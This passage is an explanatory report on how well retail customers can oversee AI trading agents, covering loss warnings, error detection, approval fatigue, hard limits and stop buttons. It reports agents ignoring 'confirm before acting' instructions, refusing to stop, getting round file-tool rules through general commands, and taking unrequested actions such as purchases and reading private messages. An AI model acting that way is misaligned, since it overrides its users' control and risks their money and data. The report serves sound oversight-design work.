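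The timing of a warning may matter as well. In 2008, Barron, Leider and Stack found that people were more likely to ignore a written warning if they had already had a run of safe outcomes. An agent's owner who first reads about a possible $3,000 loss after twelve winning weeks is in that position. It would be better to show the warning before the agent's first trade.

### What mandatory loss warnings have achieved

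ESMA (2018), the EU's markets regulator, required firms selling contracts for difference (CFDs) to display the percentage of their retail accounts that lost money. Firms must recalculate the figure every three months and show it in type at least as large as the main text, according to Better Regulation's *Annex II Risk warnings*.

Most retail CFD customers still lose money. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) includes ESMA figures in its survey of other countries, which show that typically 74% to 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money before the rules. Pound Sterling Live's *Even at Major UK Brokers, Most CFD Accounts Lost Money, Report Finds* gives more recent disclosures from large UK brokers, ranging from around 68% at IG and CMC Markets to over 81% at Swissquote. These ranges cover different firms, so they don't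 show a clear improvement. Any improvement would also be hard to credit to the warning, because ESMA also capped leverage and guaranteed that clients couldn't lose more than was in their accounts.

Loss rates are an unreliable test of a warning. If half the potential customers read it and stay away, the warning has worked well, but the percentage of remaining customers who lose money may not change. The number of people who trade is a better measure, and India has good data on it.

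SEBI requires brokers to show a warning when customers log in. The warning must cover at least half the screen, according to Studycafe's *SEBI Study Reveals Rs 1 Lakh Crore F&O Trading Losses*. It begins by saying that 9 out of 10 individual traders in stock futures and options made net losses, according to Bank of America's *Risk Disclosures on Derivatives*. The warning's figures come from a January 2023 study. Patankar and Rath, who work at SEBI, report that the number of individual traders still grew from 6.7 million in the year to March 2023 to 10.6 million two years later.

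The number fell to 8.8 million the following year, after SEBI restricted the products themselves. From November 2024, it raised the minimum contract size and limited each exchange to weekly contracts on one index, among other measures. The share of traders who lost money fell from 91.1% to 90.9% and then to 87.7% over the three years to March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The timing suggests the restrictions had more effect than the warning, but taxes and market conditions also changed, and SEBI doesn't claim to have established the cause.

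In a media release, Australia's regulator, ASIC (2026), credits the CFD restrictions it introduced in 2021 with reducing the risk of significant harm. Yet 133,674 retail clients lost money on CFDs in the year to June 2024, according to ASIC's *Risky business* (2026).

Warnings may still help a little. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran an experiment on advertisements for high-risk investments. The findings, reported in *Choosing wisely* (2020), supported the regulator's proposal to make a temporary risk warning permanent. But the rest of the screen can work against a warning. In *Trading is a losing game*, Andrade, Costa and colleagues audited CFD apps for deceptive design and raised the possibility that such design counteracts the mandatory loss figures.

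The percentage of losing accounts also leaves out the size of the losses. Finance Magnates' *ESMA's 'Loss-Making' Numbers Are Misleading* makes this objection on behalf of brokers, and cites one whose losing clients had mostly lost less than £100. For the example agent, the same omission would make the results look better than they are. After twelve weeks, only 39% of its customers would have lost money, a far smaller share than at any of the CFD brokers above, but they would have lost about $2,640 on average, while the winners would have gained $1,200 each.

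Rachana Baid is dean of NISM, an Indian training institute that SEBI founded. In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), she says she thinks the warnings fail because every trader "believes the aggregate describes someone else". She proposes showing customers their own profit and loss, after all costs, at every login, and testing such measures in randomized trials. That could work well for option buyers, whose records usually include many losses. But it would reassure 61% of the example agent's customers, whose records would show twelve gains and no losses.

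Those customers need the pooled results of everyone who has run a similar agent, including how much they gained or lost: "Of every 100 customers who used this strategy for 12 weeks, 61 gained $1,200 and 39 lost about $2,640 on average." A brokerage with thousands of agentic accounts could calculate this for common strategies, as long as it counted the accounts that customers had closed.

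## Whether people catch mistakes by watching

A loss warning can prepare customers for bad results, but customers who want to stop a faulty agent first have to notice its mistakes. Researchers can measure how well people do this by showing them a mix of correct and faulty work and asking which is which:

- detection rate = faulty results the user rejects ÷ all faulty results
- false alarm rate = correct results the user rejects ÷ all correct results

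Both rates matter, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate but gets no use from the agent. Researchers also ask people how confident they are in each answer. If people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, they can use their doubts to decide what to check again.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether customers catch a live trading agent's mistakes by watching it. The studies in Ren and colleagues' survey test trading agents and their records, not the people who watch them. The closest evidence comes from studies of people overseeing agents that browse the web, write code or edit spreadsheets, and of people judging financial advice and credit decisions.

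### A clearer display that caught no more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for following an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows the agent's plan, a log of its actions, summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology firm took part in each study.

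In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, ordering a pizza went wrong in 1 of 9, collecting tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and comparing aquarium passes in 10 of 12. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. A trading customer could make the same mistake by trusting "I bought 16 shares" in the chat without checking the broker's record.

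The second study tested three kinds of summary, with the full log still available. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Part of the gap may be due to the tasks, which differed for each summary. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests why the flowchart did worst. A flowchart showing that a trading agent scanned the market, read the news, checked the cash and bought would also look reasonable, even if the agent had misread the news.

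For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the log and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the existing display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| Result | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
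| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Participants caught errors faster with the new display but did not catch more of them. They also became more confident, especially when they were wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are imprecise, and the rise in confidence about missed errors could be much smaller than it looks.

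The checklist's green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's log, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a check mark. A trading dashboard could avoid some of these errors by checking items against the broker's record instead, which would work for a spending limit but not for an instruction to read the news.

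### Errors that pass the automatic checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared flagged errors with silent ones. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

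Participants readily found the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they left a silent defect in place, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Agent's code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
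| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following all these steps. The biggest drop was between checking something and checking something relevant. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the problem, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

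Trading customers can make the same mistake. Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell any stock that falls 5% below its purchase price, but the agent measures the fall from the previous day's close. The customer could check every sale in the feed and find a 5% fall before each one. The error would show up only in stocks the agent should have sold but kept, such as one that fell 2% a day for the three days after the customer bought it, and the feed would have no sale to check for those.

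Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. If trading is similar, knowing how markets work will help a customer more than experience with AI agents.

After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect, averaging 4.1 when they caught one and 3.5 when they missed one. Dashboard designers may therefore learn more about whether customers have really reviewed a trade by asking what they checked than by asking whether they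 are sure.

Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Taking part in the agent's decisions

In these studies, people mostly judged finished work. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, instead tested involving the user at each step. Their Microsoft Excel agent, Pista, pauses at each important change, shows the formula and the reason for it, and lets the user correct that step before it continues. Sixteen participants did one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

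Participants understood Pista's work better. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.4 relevant points, compared with 2.9 for the other version. They also sent shorter instructions and felt more in control. But the results for errors were much closer. With Pista, participants and the software together detected 2.12 problems per session, and the finished spreadsheets met 53% of the requirements, compared with 1.75 problems and 50% with the other version.

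The researchers conclude that taking part in the agent's work helped people find errors that a later review would have missed. They base this on what participants said, since nobody repeated the same task with only a later review. The researchers did not plant a known number of errors, so the study can't show what share of errors people caught. The study is good evidence that taking part helps people follow an agent's work, but weak evidence that it helps them catch more mistakes. One participant said that trusting Pista more made them feel less need to check thoroughly.

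*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite in their study of agents' reports, describes a larger comparison. In it, 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy centered on a plan, which suggests a different benefit of getting involved early. But once a problematic action was visible, participants using that strategy were not much better at stopping it. Even with the controls, they intervened only if they recognized that a decision was needed.

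This suggests that a trading customer may prevent more mistakes by spending ten minutes on the instructions than ten minutes watching the feed. Some experienced users of agents already work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, who set limits in advance and planned with the agent, and also monitored it and reviewed its work. The interviews describe these habits but don't measure how many errors each one catches.

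### When explanations make errors harder to see

Before today's agents existed, researchers found that showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its predictions.

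People who saw how the two-fact formula worked were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact formula, even though following them would have made their own estimates more accurate. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

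These participants could predict the formula's estimates but were worse at judging them, so a dashboard might likewise help customers predict an agent while making them worse at judging it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better when they had written down their own estimate before seeing the formula's. A trading dashboard could likewise mark orders that are unusual for the account and prompt customers to say what they expect the agent to do.

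*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports a similar experiment with 8,860 adults. Participants could accept or challenge five credit decisions made with an algorithm, three of which were wrong. They all saw the same applications and decisions but received different explanations. Most of the rows below give the share of people who judged correctly, to the nearest percentage point or so.

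| Decision | All available data | Factors the algorithm used | Factors plus data details | Factors, data details and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Wrong because one factor dominated | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong because it ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Average over all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
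| Share confident that they could challenge a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Almost everyone caught the incorrect data, because they could compare two entries on the screen. Flawed logic was harder to catch, especially for people who saw the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed the rule instead of asking whether the rule was good. Yet every group that was told something about how the algorithm worked was more confident than the group that saw only the data.

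A trading agent's explanation could have the same effect. If the panel shows "Bought because the price fell 2%", a customer can easily confirm the fall and may never check whether the company has just lost its biggest client.

### Investors judging AI advice

People seem to judge financial AI partly by its manner. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), 64 people played investors with set preferences, such as steady dividends. Each discussed several companies with an AI adviser and rated them as investments, and the researchers compared these ratings with a financial expert's scores. Participants did not seem to notice how good or bad the advice was. They preferred and trusted an extroverted adviser, although it gave worse advice than a conscientious one.

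The models in that experiment are now old, so it doesn't show how good current AI advice is. But better models don't necessarily make people better at recognizing the bad advice that remains. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 US adults, the style of the advice and how its source was labeled both affected how people evaluated it. Trust correlated most strongly with their intention to rely on the advice, but the experiment didn't test whether they acted on it with real money.

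The FCA also commissioned a survey in April 2026 that covered AI tools acting on consumers' behalf. It asked about attitudes and reported behavior, so it can't show whether people would notice an agent's mistakes. The programming participants, for example, reported high confidence even though most of their silent defects remained.

### What should carry over to trading

Customers should be able to catch an order that doesn't match a clear instruction. If they asked for 16 shares and the agent bought 160, the dashboard can show the two numbers side by side, much like the incorrect data in the credit experiment. Checking an order is easier than reviewing code because an order has only a few fields.

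Poor judgment will probably be much harder to catch. A careful participant in the programming and web-browsing studies could establish that an answer was wrong, but a user can't check a trade that way on the day it is made. The result may not be known for weeks, and even then it may depend more on luck than on judgment.

A loss is therefore a less reliable sign of a mistake than the failed check that alerted the programmers. Suppose an agent's sound decisions make money 55% of the time and its poor ones 45% of the time. It makes 100 trades, of which 20 are poor decisions, and the customer reviews only those that lose money. On average, 11 of the poor decisions and 36 of the sound ones will lose money. About 23% of the 47 trades the customer reviews will be poor decisions, barely more than the 20% they would find by picking trades at random. They will not review the other nine poor decisions,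 because those made a profit.

False confidence seems likely to carry over to trading too. It appeared in web browsing, programming and credit decisions, and in the programming study it persisted despite clear feedback about which answers had been wrong. Trading customers rarely get feedback that clear, so they may not improve with practice as the programmers did.

People may catch fewer mistakes in everyday use than they did in the laboratory. At least half the results were faulty in the third web-browsing study, the programming study and the credit experiment, and participants had a reason to look for errors. A customer whose agent makes one mistake in a hundred orders would see long runs of correct ones, and the programming study suggests that even one correct result may make people less careful. False alarms are also more of a burden when mistakes are rare. At that error rate, a customer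 who caught half the mistakes but wrongly questioned 8% of correct orders would question about 16 correct orders for every mistake they caught.

Checking also takes time. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. At that pace, checking ten trades would take nearly two hours. A customer who takes ten minutes to find a mistake in a market order will usually find it after the order has executed. A Social Science Research Council primer, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, argues that people need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before a small error becomes a serious one.

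Other differences could help trading customers catch mistakes. They have their own money at stake, while some of the programmers said the tasks felt too unimportant to check closely. Customers may also watch one agent for months and learn what its usual orders look like, whereas the participants had about an hour with unfamiliar tasks. But a typical agentic account is small, so many customers may not think an hour of checking is worth it.

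A brokerage could use simulated accounts to answer much of the question of whether people catch mistakes by watching. It could plant known mistakes in an agent's trades, such as a duplicate order, a trade that breaks a rule and a purchase based on an outdated report. It could then randomly assign customers to different dashboards and make profits unrelated to the quality of the agent's decisions. How often customers caught the mistakes, and how often they flagged sound trades, would show whether a dashboard helps. Comparing detection rates for profitable and unprofitable mistakes would show how far customers were judging the agent by its luck.

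## Approvals, limits and the stop button

Some controls protect customers even if they don't notice an agent's mistakes. For example, if a brokerage doesn't let agents trade options, an agent can't lose a customer's money on them. A stop button helps only if the customer notices the problem and presses it.

### What the agent may trade

An agent can't place an order if the brokerage has no tool for it. Agents on Robinhood can trade cryptocurrency, for example, but they can't transfer, stake or lend it, according to Finder. The ban on transfers is especially valuable because after a bad purchase the customer still owns something they can sell, but after a mistaken transfer to a stranger they may have nothing.

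These restrictions also rule out some sensible trades. If an agent can't combine several options contracts in one order, it can't place a single order that buys one option and sells another to offset part of the cost.

Restrictions on the type of trade don't prevent bad choices within that type. An agent limited to stocks can still put the whole account into one small company. The list of permitted trades can also grow. Agents can discover new tools while they run, so one that a customer connected to trade stocks might later be able to trade options, unless the brokerage asks for consent first.

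How much a customer can lose also depends on the type of account. Under Robinhood's pre-release agreement for employee testers, the agentic account could be a margin account, in which customers can borrow money and lose more than they put in.

### Hard limits

A hard limit is one the platform enforces whatever the agent decides. It might cap the size of an order, the number of orders in a day or the total loss. Coinbase for Agents lets users set capital limits, permitted assets and a maximum trade size, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Robinhood's product page lists a separate account and trade approvals among its controls, but no cap on order size or losses. Robinhood's credit card for agents, launched in May, does have a spending limit "that only you control" (Robinhood, 2026).

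Typing "never spend more than $100 on one order" into a chat does not create a hard limit, because the model may not follow it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 56 of them, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the software had dropped it while condensing a long conversation. A trading agent could lose its $100 rule the same way after a few weeks.

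Even a cap that software enforces can have gaps. In 77 of the reports, rules on an agent's built-in file tools did not cover commands the agent could run by other means. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with one tool could delete it with a general-purpose command. A trading agent with a $100 cap on each order could place ten orders for the same stock. A cap on the total holding would prevent this, because it applies to the orders combined.

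Limits can also block good trades. A $100 cap would prevent an agent from rebalancing a $5,000 account in a few orders. A loss limit acts only after prices have moved. If the account's only stock closes at $50 and opens the next morning at $35, the account has lost 30% before a 5% limit can take effect. Selling everything at that point also means missing any recovery.

### Who asks for approval

Trade approval is on by default for Robinhood's in-app agents, but customers can turn it off, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reported on October 1. Approvals for outside agents are still rolling out, and some customers don't have them, according to Finder's guide, which was written after Robinhood announced the in-app agents in September.

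Customers without that setting can tell an outside agent to show them each order first, but this is only an instruction to the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

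The AI application may also ask for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Claude and Codex also asked by default, though both sometimes appeared to let an AI reviewer decide instead. Robinhood has separate tools for simulating and placing orders, so an application that sets permissions for each tool could let the agent simulate orders freely but ask the user before placing one.

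Approval works best when the order clearly conflicts with the instruction. It takes the customer's time, and the price may move while the order waits. It also makes frequent trading impractical. A regular US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so an agent that proposed one order a minute would send 390 approval requests.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones. The best evidence comes from software developers, whose coding agents request permission to change files or run commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

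| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check more carefully if the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

One interviewee said that approving each request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People were describing their own habits, so the share who approve without reading may be higher than reported.

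Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that, in practice, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them bad, and two users each approve 93%. A careful user might reject all 50 bad proposals and another 20 by mistake, while a careless user might reject 70 at random and catch only three or four of the bad ones.

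The evidence on interruptions is weaker. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents while the agents were working. This suggests the habit is common, but the figure doesn't show how often people do it or whether they act in time.

In the file reports, Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because the user had switched off all prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some cases involved both problems. People are more likely to report a disaster than an uneventful session, so these numbers don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm.

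A trading request is easier to read than a computer command, but "Buy 16 shares of Ford at up to $12.50" doesn't show whether the purchase would repeat an order that is still open or put 70% of the account into one company. A better request would add the total cost, the percentage of the account that would then be in Ford, and any open orders for the same stock.

An "always allow" button reduces approval requests, but it can gradually remove the protection they provide. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked for approval while the agent was running. They warn that each "always allow" click widens what the agent can do, and that systems have no principled way of narrowing it again. On a trading platform, such permissions could expire after a week or apply only to small orders.

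### Rules written in advance

Customers could instead write rules before the agent starts, but a controlled experiment suggests this may not protect them better. In August 2026, Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

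The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Result | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
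|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least, mainly because people rarely used them to allow or forbid actions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant asked, they usually agreed. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group.

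The AI reviewer referred all seven of these actions to participants, who approved almost half of them. The weak point was the participants' decisions, not the reviewer's ability to spot the actions. An automated reviewer for a trading agent could likewise correctly flag a strange order, and the customer could still approve it.

It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", so those who most opposed an action may have blocked it in advance. But that can't explain the whole gap. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw the request approved it. Even if the other four participants had all seen it and refused, the rate would have been 54%, compared with 32% for people who were asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions, but Yan did not test this.

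The results have other limits. Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between rules and automated review was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes and involved no real purchases. Participants may also have wanted some of the extra actions. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

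The most useful rules for a trading customer are probably those that let them decide in advance. A ban on options trading works even while the customer is asleep, but a rule that the agent must ask before trading options works only if the customer reads the request and refuses a bad one.

Software can enforce rules about orders more reliably than rules about the broad categories in Yan's study. An order contains a ticker symbol, a quantity and an asset type, so a brokerage can check many trading rules without using a model to interpret anything. Yan separately tested an AI model that sorted software tools into similar categories. With a "never" rule for one type of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type.

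### Testing whether approval is real

An "approvals on" setting shows only that the customer has to press a button. Hsu and colleagues propose reliability profiles for financial agents that assess approval by whether reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If the log shows that reviewers consistently accept requests by reflex, the agent gets the same autonomy rating as one that acts by itself and asks for help only when needed.

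Approval times and rejection rates are easy to collect but can mislead. A customer may read all the details of a $20 purchase in three seconds, or take ten minutes to approve it because they were doing something else. A customer with an excellent agent should rarely reject anything, so a low rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean they approve purchases without checking them.

Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest a more direct test, in which the firm occasionally inserts a proposal that is clearly wrong and measures how often reviewers catch it. The system intercepts the proposal even if the reviewer approves it, so it does no harm. A brokerage could insert an order for ten times the requested number of shares, or a purchase that breaks the customer's written rule:

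- catch rate = planted bad orders the customer rejects ÷ all planted bad orders

A customer who rejects 8 of 20 planted bad orders has a catch rate of 40%, but with so few orders the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. If the brokerage planted one bad order in every 50 requests, it would need 1,000 requests to plant all 20. Pooling results from many customers would be faster, but it would not identify which of them had stopped reading.

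Planted orders would take up customers' time, and a customer who mistook one for a real proposal might act on it in another account. The brokerage should therefore get customers' consent before the test and tell them that an order was planted as soon as they have decided on it.

If users catch few of an agent's mistakes, adding more approval prompts isn't necessarily the right fix. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent with no approvals can be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback, if software blocks forbidden actions and the firm has tested how the agent shuts down. For a customer who approves everything within two seconds, a low cap on orders would probably protect them better than another button.

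### What stopping leaves in place

An agent can't place new orders once a customer disconnects it, but its earlier orders may still execute. Under Robinhood's pre-release agreement for employee testers, disabling the agent, pausing an automation or turning approvals on "does not cancel, reverse, or unwind" an order that Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ, but disconnecting an agent is still a separate step from cancelling an order.

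Suppose an agent orders 16 shares of Ford, and the customer disconnects the agent after the brokerage has bought 10. The order for the other six can still execute. An outside agent loses access to the cancellation tool when it is disconnected, so the customer has to cancel the order in the brokerage's app.

The 10 shares stay in the account too. If the customer was relying on the agent to sell them after a 5% fall, it will no longer do so. The customer has to sell the shares, place an automatic sell order, or watch the price. Disconnecting also doesn't retrieve account data that the agent has already sent to an AI company.

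Customers who need to stop an agent should disconnect it first, then cancel any open orders, and then decide what to do with the holdings. Typing "stop" into the chat is less reliable because the agent has to read the message and act on it.

### A losing automation, minute by minute

The employee agreement allows automations, which are scheduled tasks, to run as often as once a minute. With approvals off, an automation can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes it.

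Consider an invented automation that buys and sells a cryptocurrency every minute. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost the account 0.2% each time. The loss grows with the number of runs:

- share of the account lost after n runs = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

The table applies this to a $1,250 account, about the average size at Robinhood. The last column assumes a hard limit that stops all trading once the loss reaches 5%.

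| Time since the start | Loss without a limit | Loss with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.0% ($12) | 1.0% ($12) |
| 20 minutes | 3.9% ($49) | 3.9% ($49) |
| 26 minutes | 5.1% ($63) | 5.1% ($63), trading stops |
| 1 hour | 11.3% ($141) | 5.1% ($63) |
| 7 hours | 56.9% ($711) | 5.1% ($63) |

A customer who responds to the first alert within five minutes loses less than the limit would allow, but one who sleeps for seven hours loses more than half the account. No single run looks alarming, since the first costs only $2.50.

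A cap on the number of orders would take effect even sooner. Each run uses two orders, so a cap of ten a day would stop the automation after five runs and a 1% loss. Trade approval would hold the first purchase until morning, and the account would lose nothing. But it would also delay the trades of an automation that was working well, which would strongly tempt users to turn approvals off.

The loss limit works here because the trading itself causes the loss. If the agent had instead bought a cryptocurrency that was falling, stopping new orders would leave the customer holding it. The platform would also have to sell it, and the price could fall further before the platform found a buyer.

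### Disputes afterwards

A dispute comes too late to prevent a trade, but it may establish what went wrong. Robinhood has promised reviews by its support team and expects them to help resolve disputes, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, but the promise doesn't cover refunding losses.

The review should work best when the instruction is precise, like the ROAR rule. If the customer asked for promising AI suppliers and the agent chose badly, there may be no mismatch to find, even if the loss is large.

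Customers should keep a record of their instructions and the order numbers, especially if the conversation took place in another company's application. They should also make any complaint outside the agent's chat, because under the employee agreement the agent does not record complaints typed there or pass them on to staff.

### The agent that sent everything

On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small amount of cryptocurrency to a stranger on X and sent its entire holding of one token instead. Its developer, pashpashpash, gives the fullest account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and permission to trade and spend freely. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

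The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money. Then its session crashed because a tool name in one message exceeded 200 characters. The developer started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit again but did not learn that it already owned millions of tokens.

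When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 of the token and then checked its balance. It saw 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought all of them, and sent them.

Estimates of the loss vary widely. The developer puts it at roughly $450,000, while ForkLog reports about $250,000, close to the figure the agent gave. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* values the tokens at $441,000 when the agent sent them, but reports that the recipient sold them for only around $40,000. A sale that large can push down the price of a thinly traded token, so the higher figures may be more than anyone could have sold the tokens for.

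This was a personal project with no brokerage involved, but it is a useful test of the controls.

| Control | Likely effect on the transfer |
|---|---|
| No transfer tool, as at Robinhood | Prevented it |
| $500 cap enforced by the wallet | Blocked it, even at the lowest valuation |
| Starting deposit of $50,000 | No protection, because the tokens came from strangers |
| Approval of each transfer | Probably caught it if the request showed the dollar value and "100% of this token" |
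| Stop button | Too late, because the whole loss occurred in one transfer |
| Dispute | No brokerage to review the case |

A hard cap is the best safeguard against this mistake, because it would still have allowed the small gifts. The agent was wrong about how much it had bought, so asking it to double-check might not have helped. According to Finder, the agent's instructions already included "make no mistakes".

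The publicity set off heavy trading in the token, and fees from that trading went to the agent's wallet. The developer reports that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, up from the original $50,000. A dashboard that showed only the change in balance would have displayed a sixfold gain.

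## How alerts, profit figures and rankings change behaviour

Apart from the limits and stop buttons, which restrict the agent, the dashboard influences the customer. A customer may disconnect a sound agent because its profit figure is falling, or choose a riskier one after seeing a list of top performers. Even an accurate dashboard can therefore lead to worse decisions. Most of the evidence comes from people who traded for themselves, so the effects may be larger or smaller for customers who use trading agents.

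### Profit figures that update all day

Suppose an agent holds a broad mix of stocks that returns 8% a year on average, with a volatility of 16%. If returns follow the normal curve and one day's return doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing a loss depends on how long the customer waits between checks:

- chance that a check shows a loss = normal probability of −(8 ÷ 16) × √(years since the last check)

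| Customer checks | Chance of a loss since the last check | Losses seen in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | 48.7% | About 1,230 |
| Every week | 47.2% | About 246 |
| Every month | 44.3% | About 53 |
| Every year | 30.9% | About 3 |

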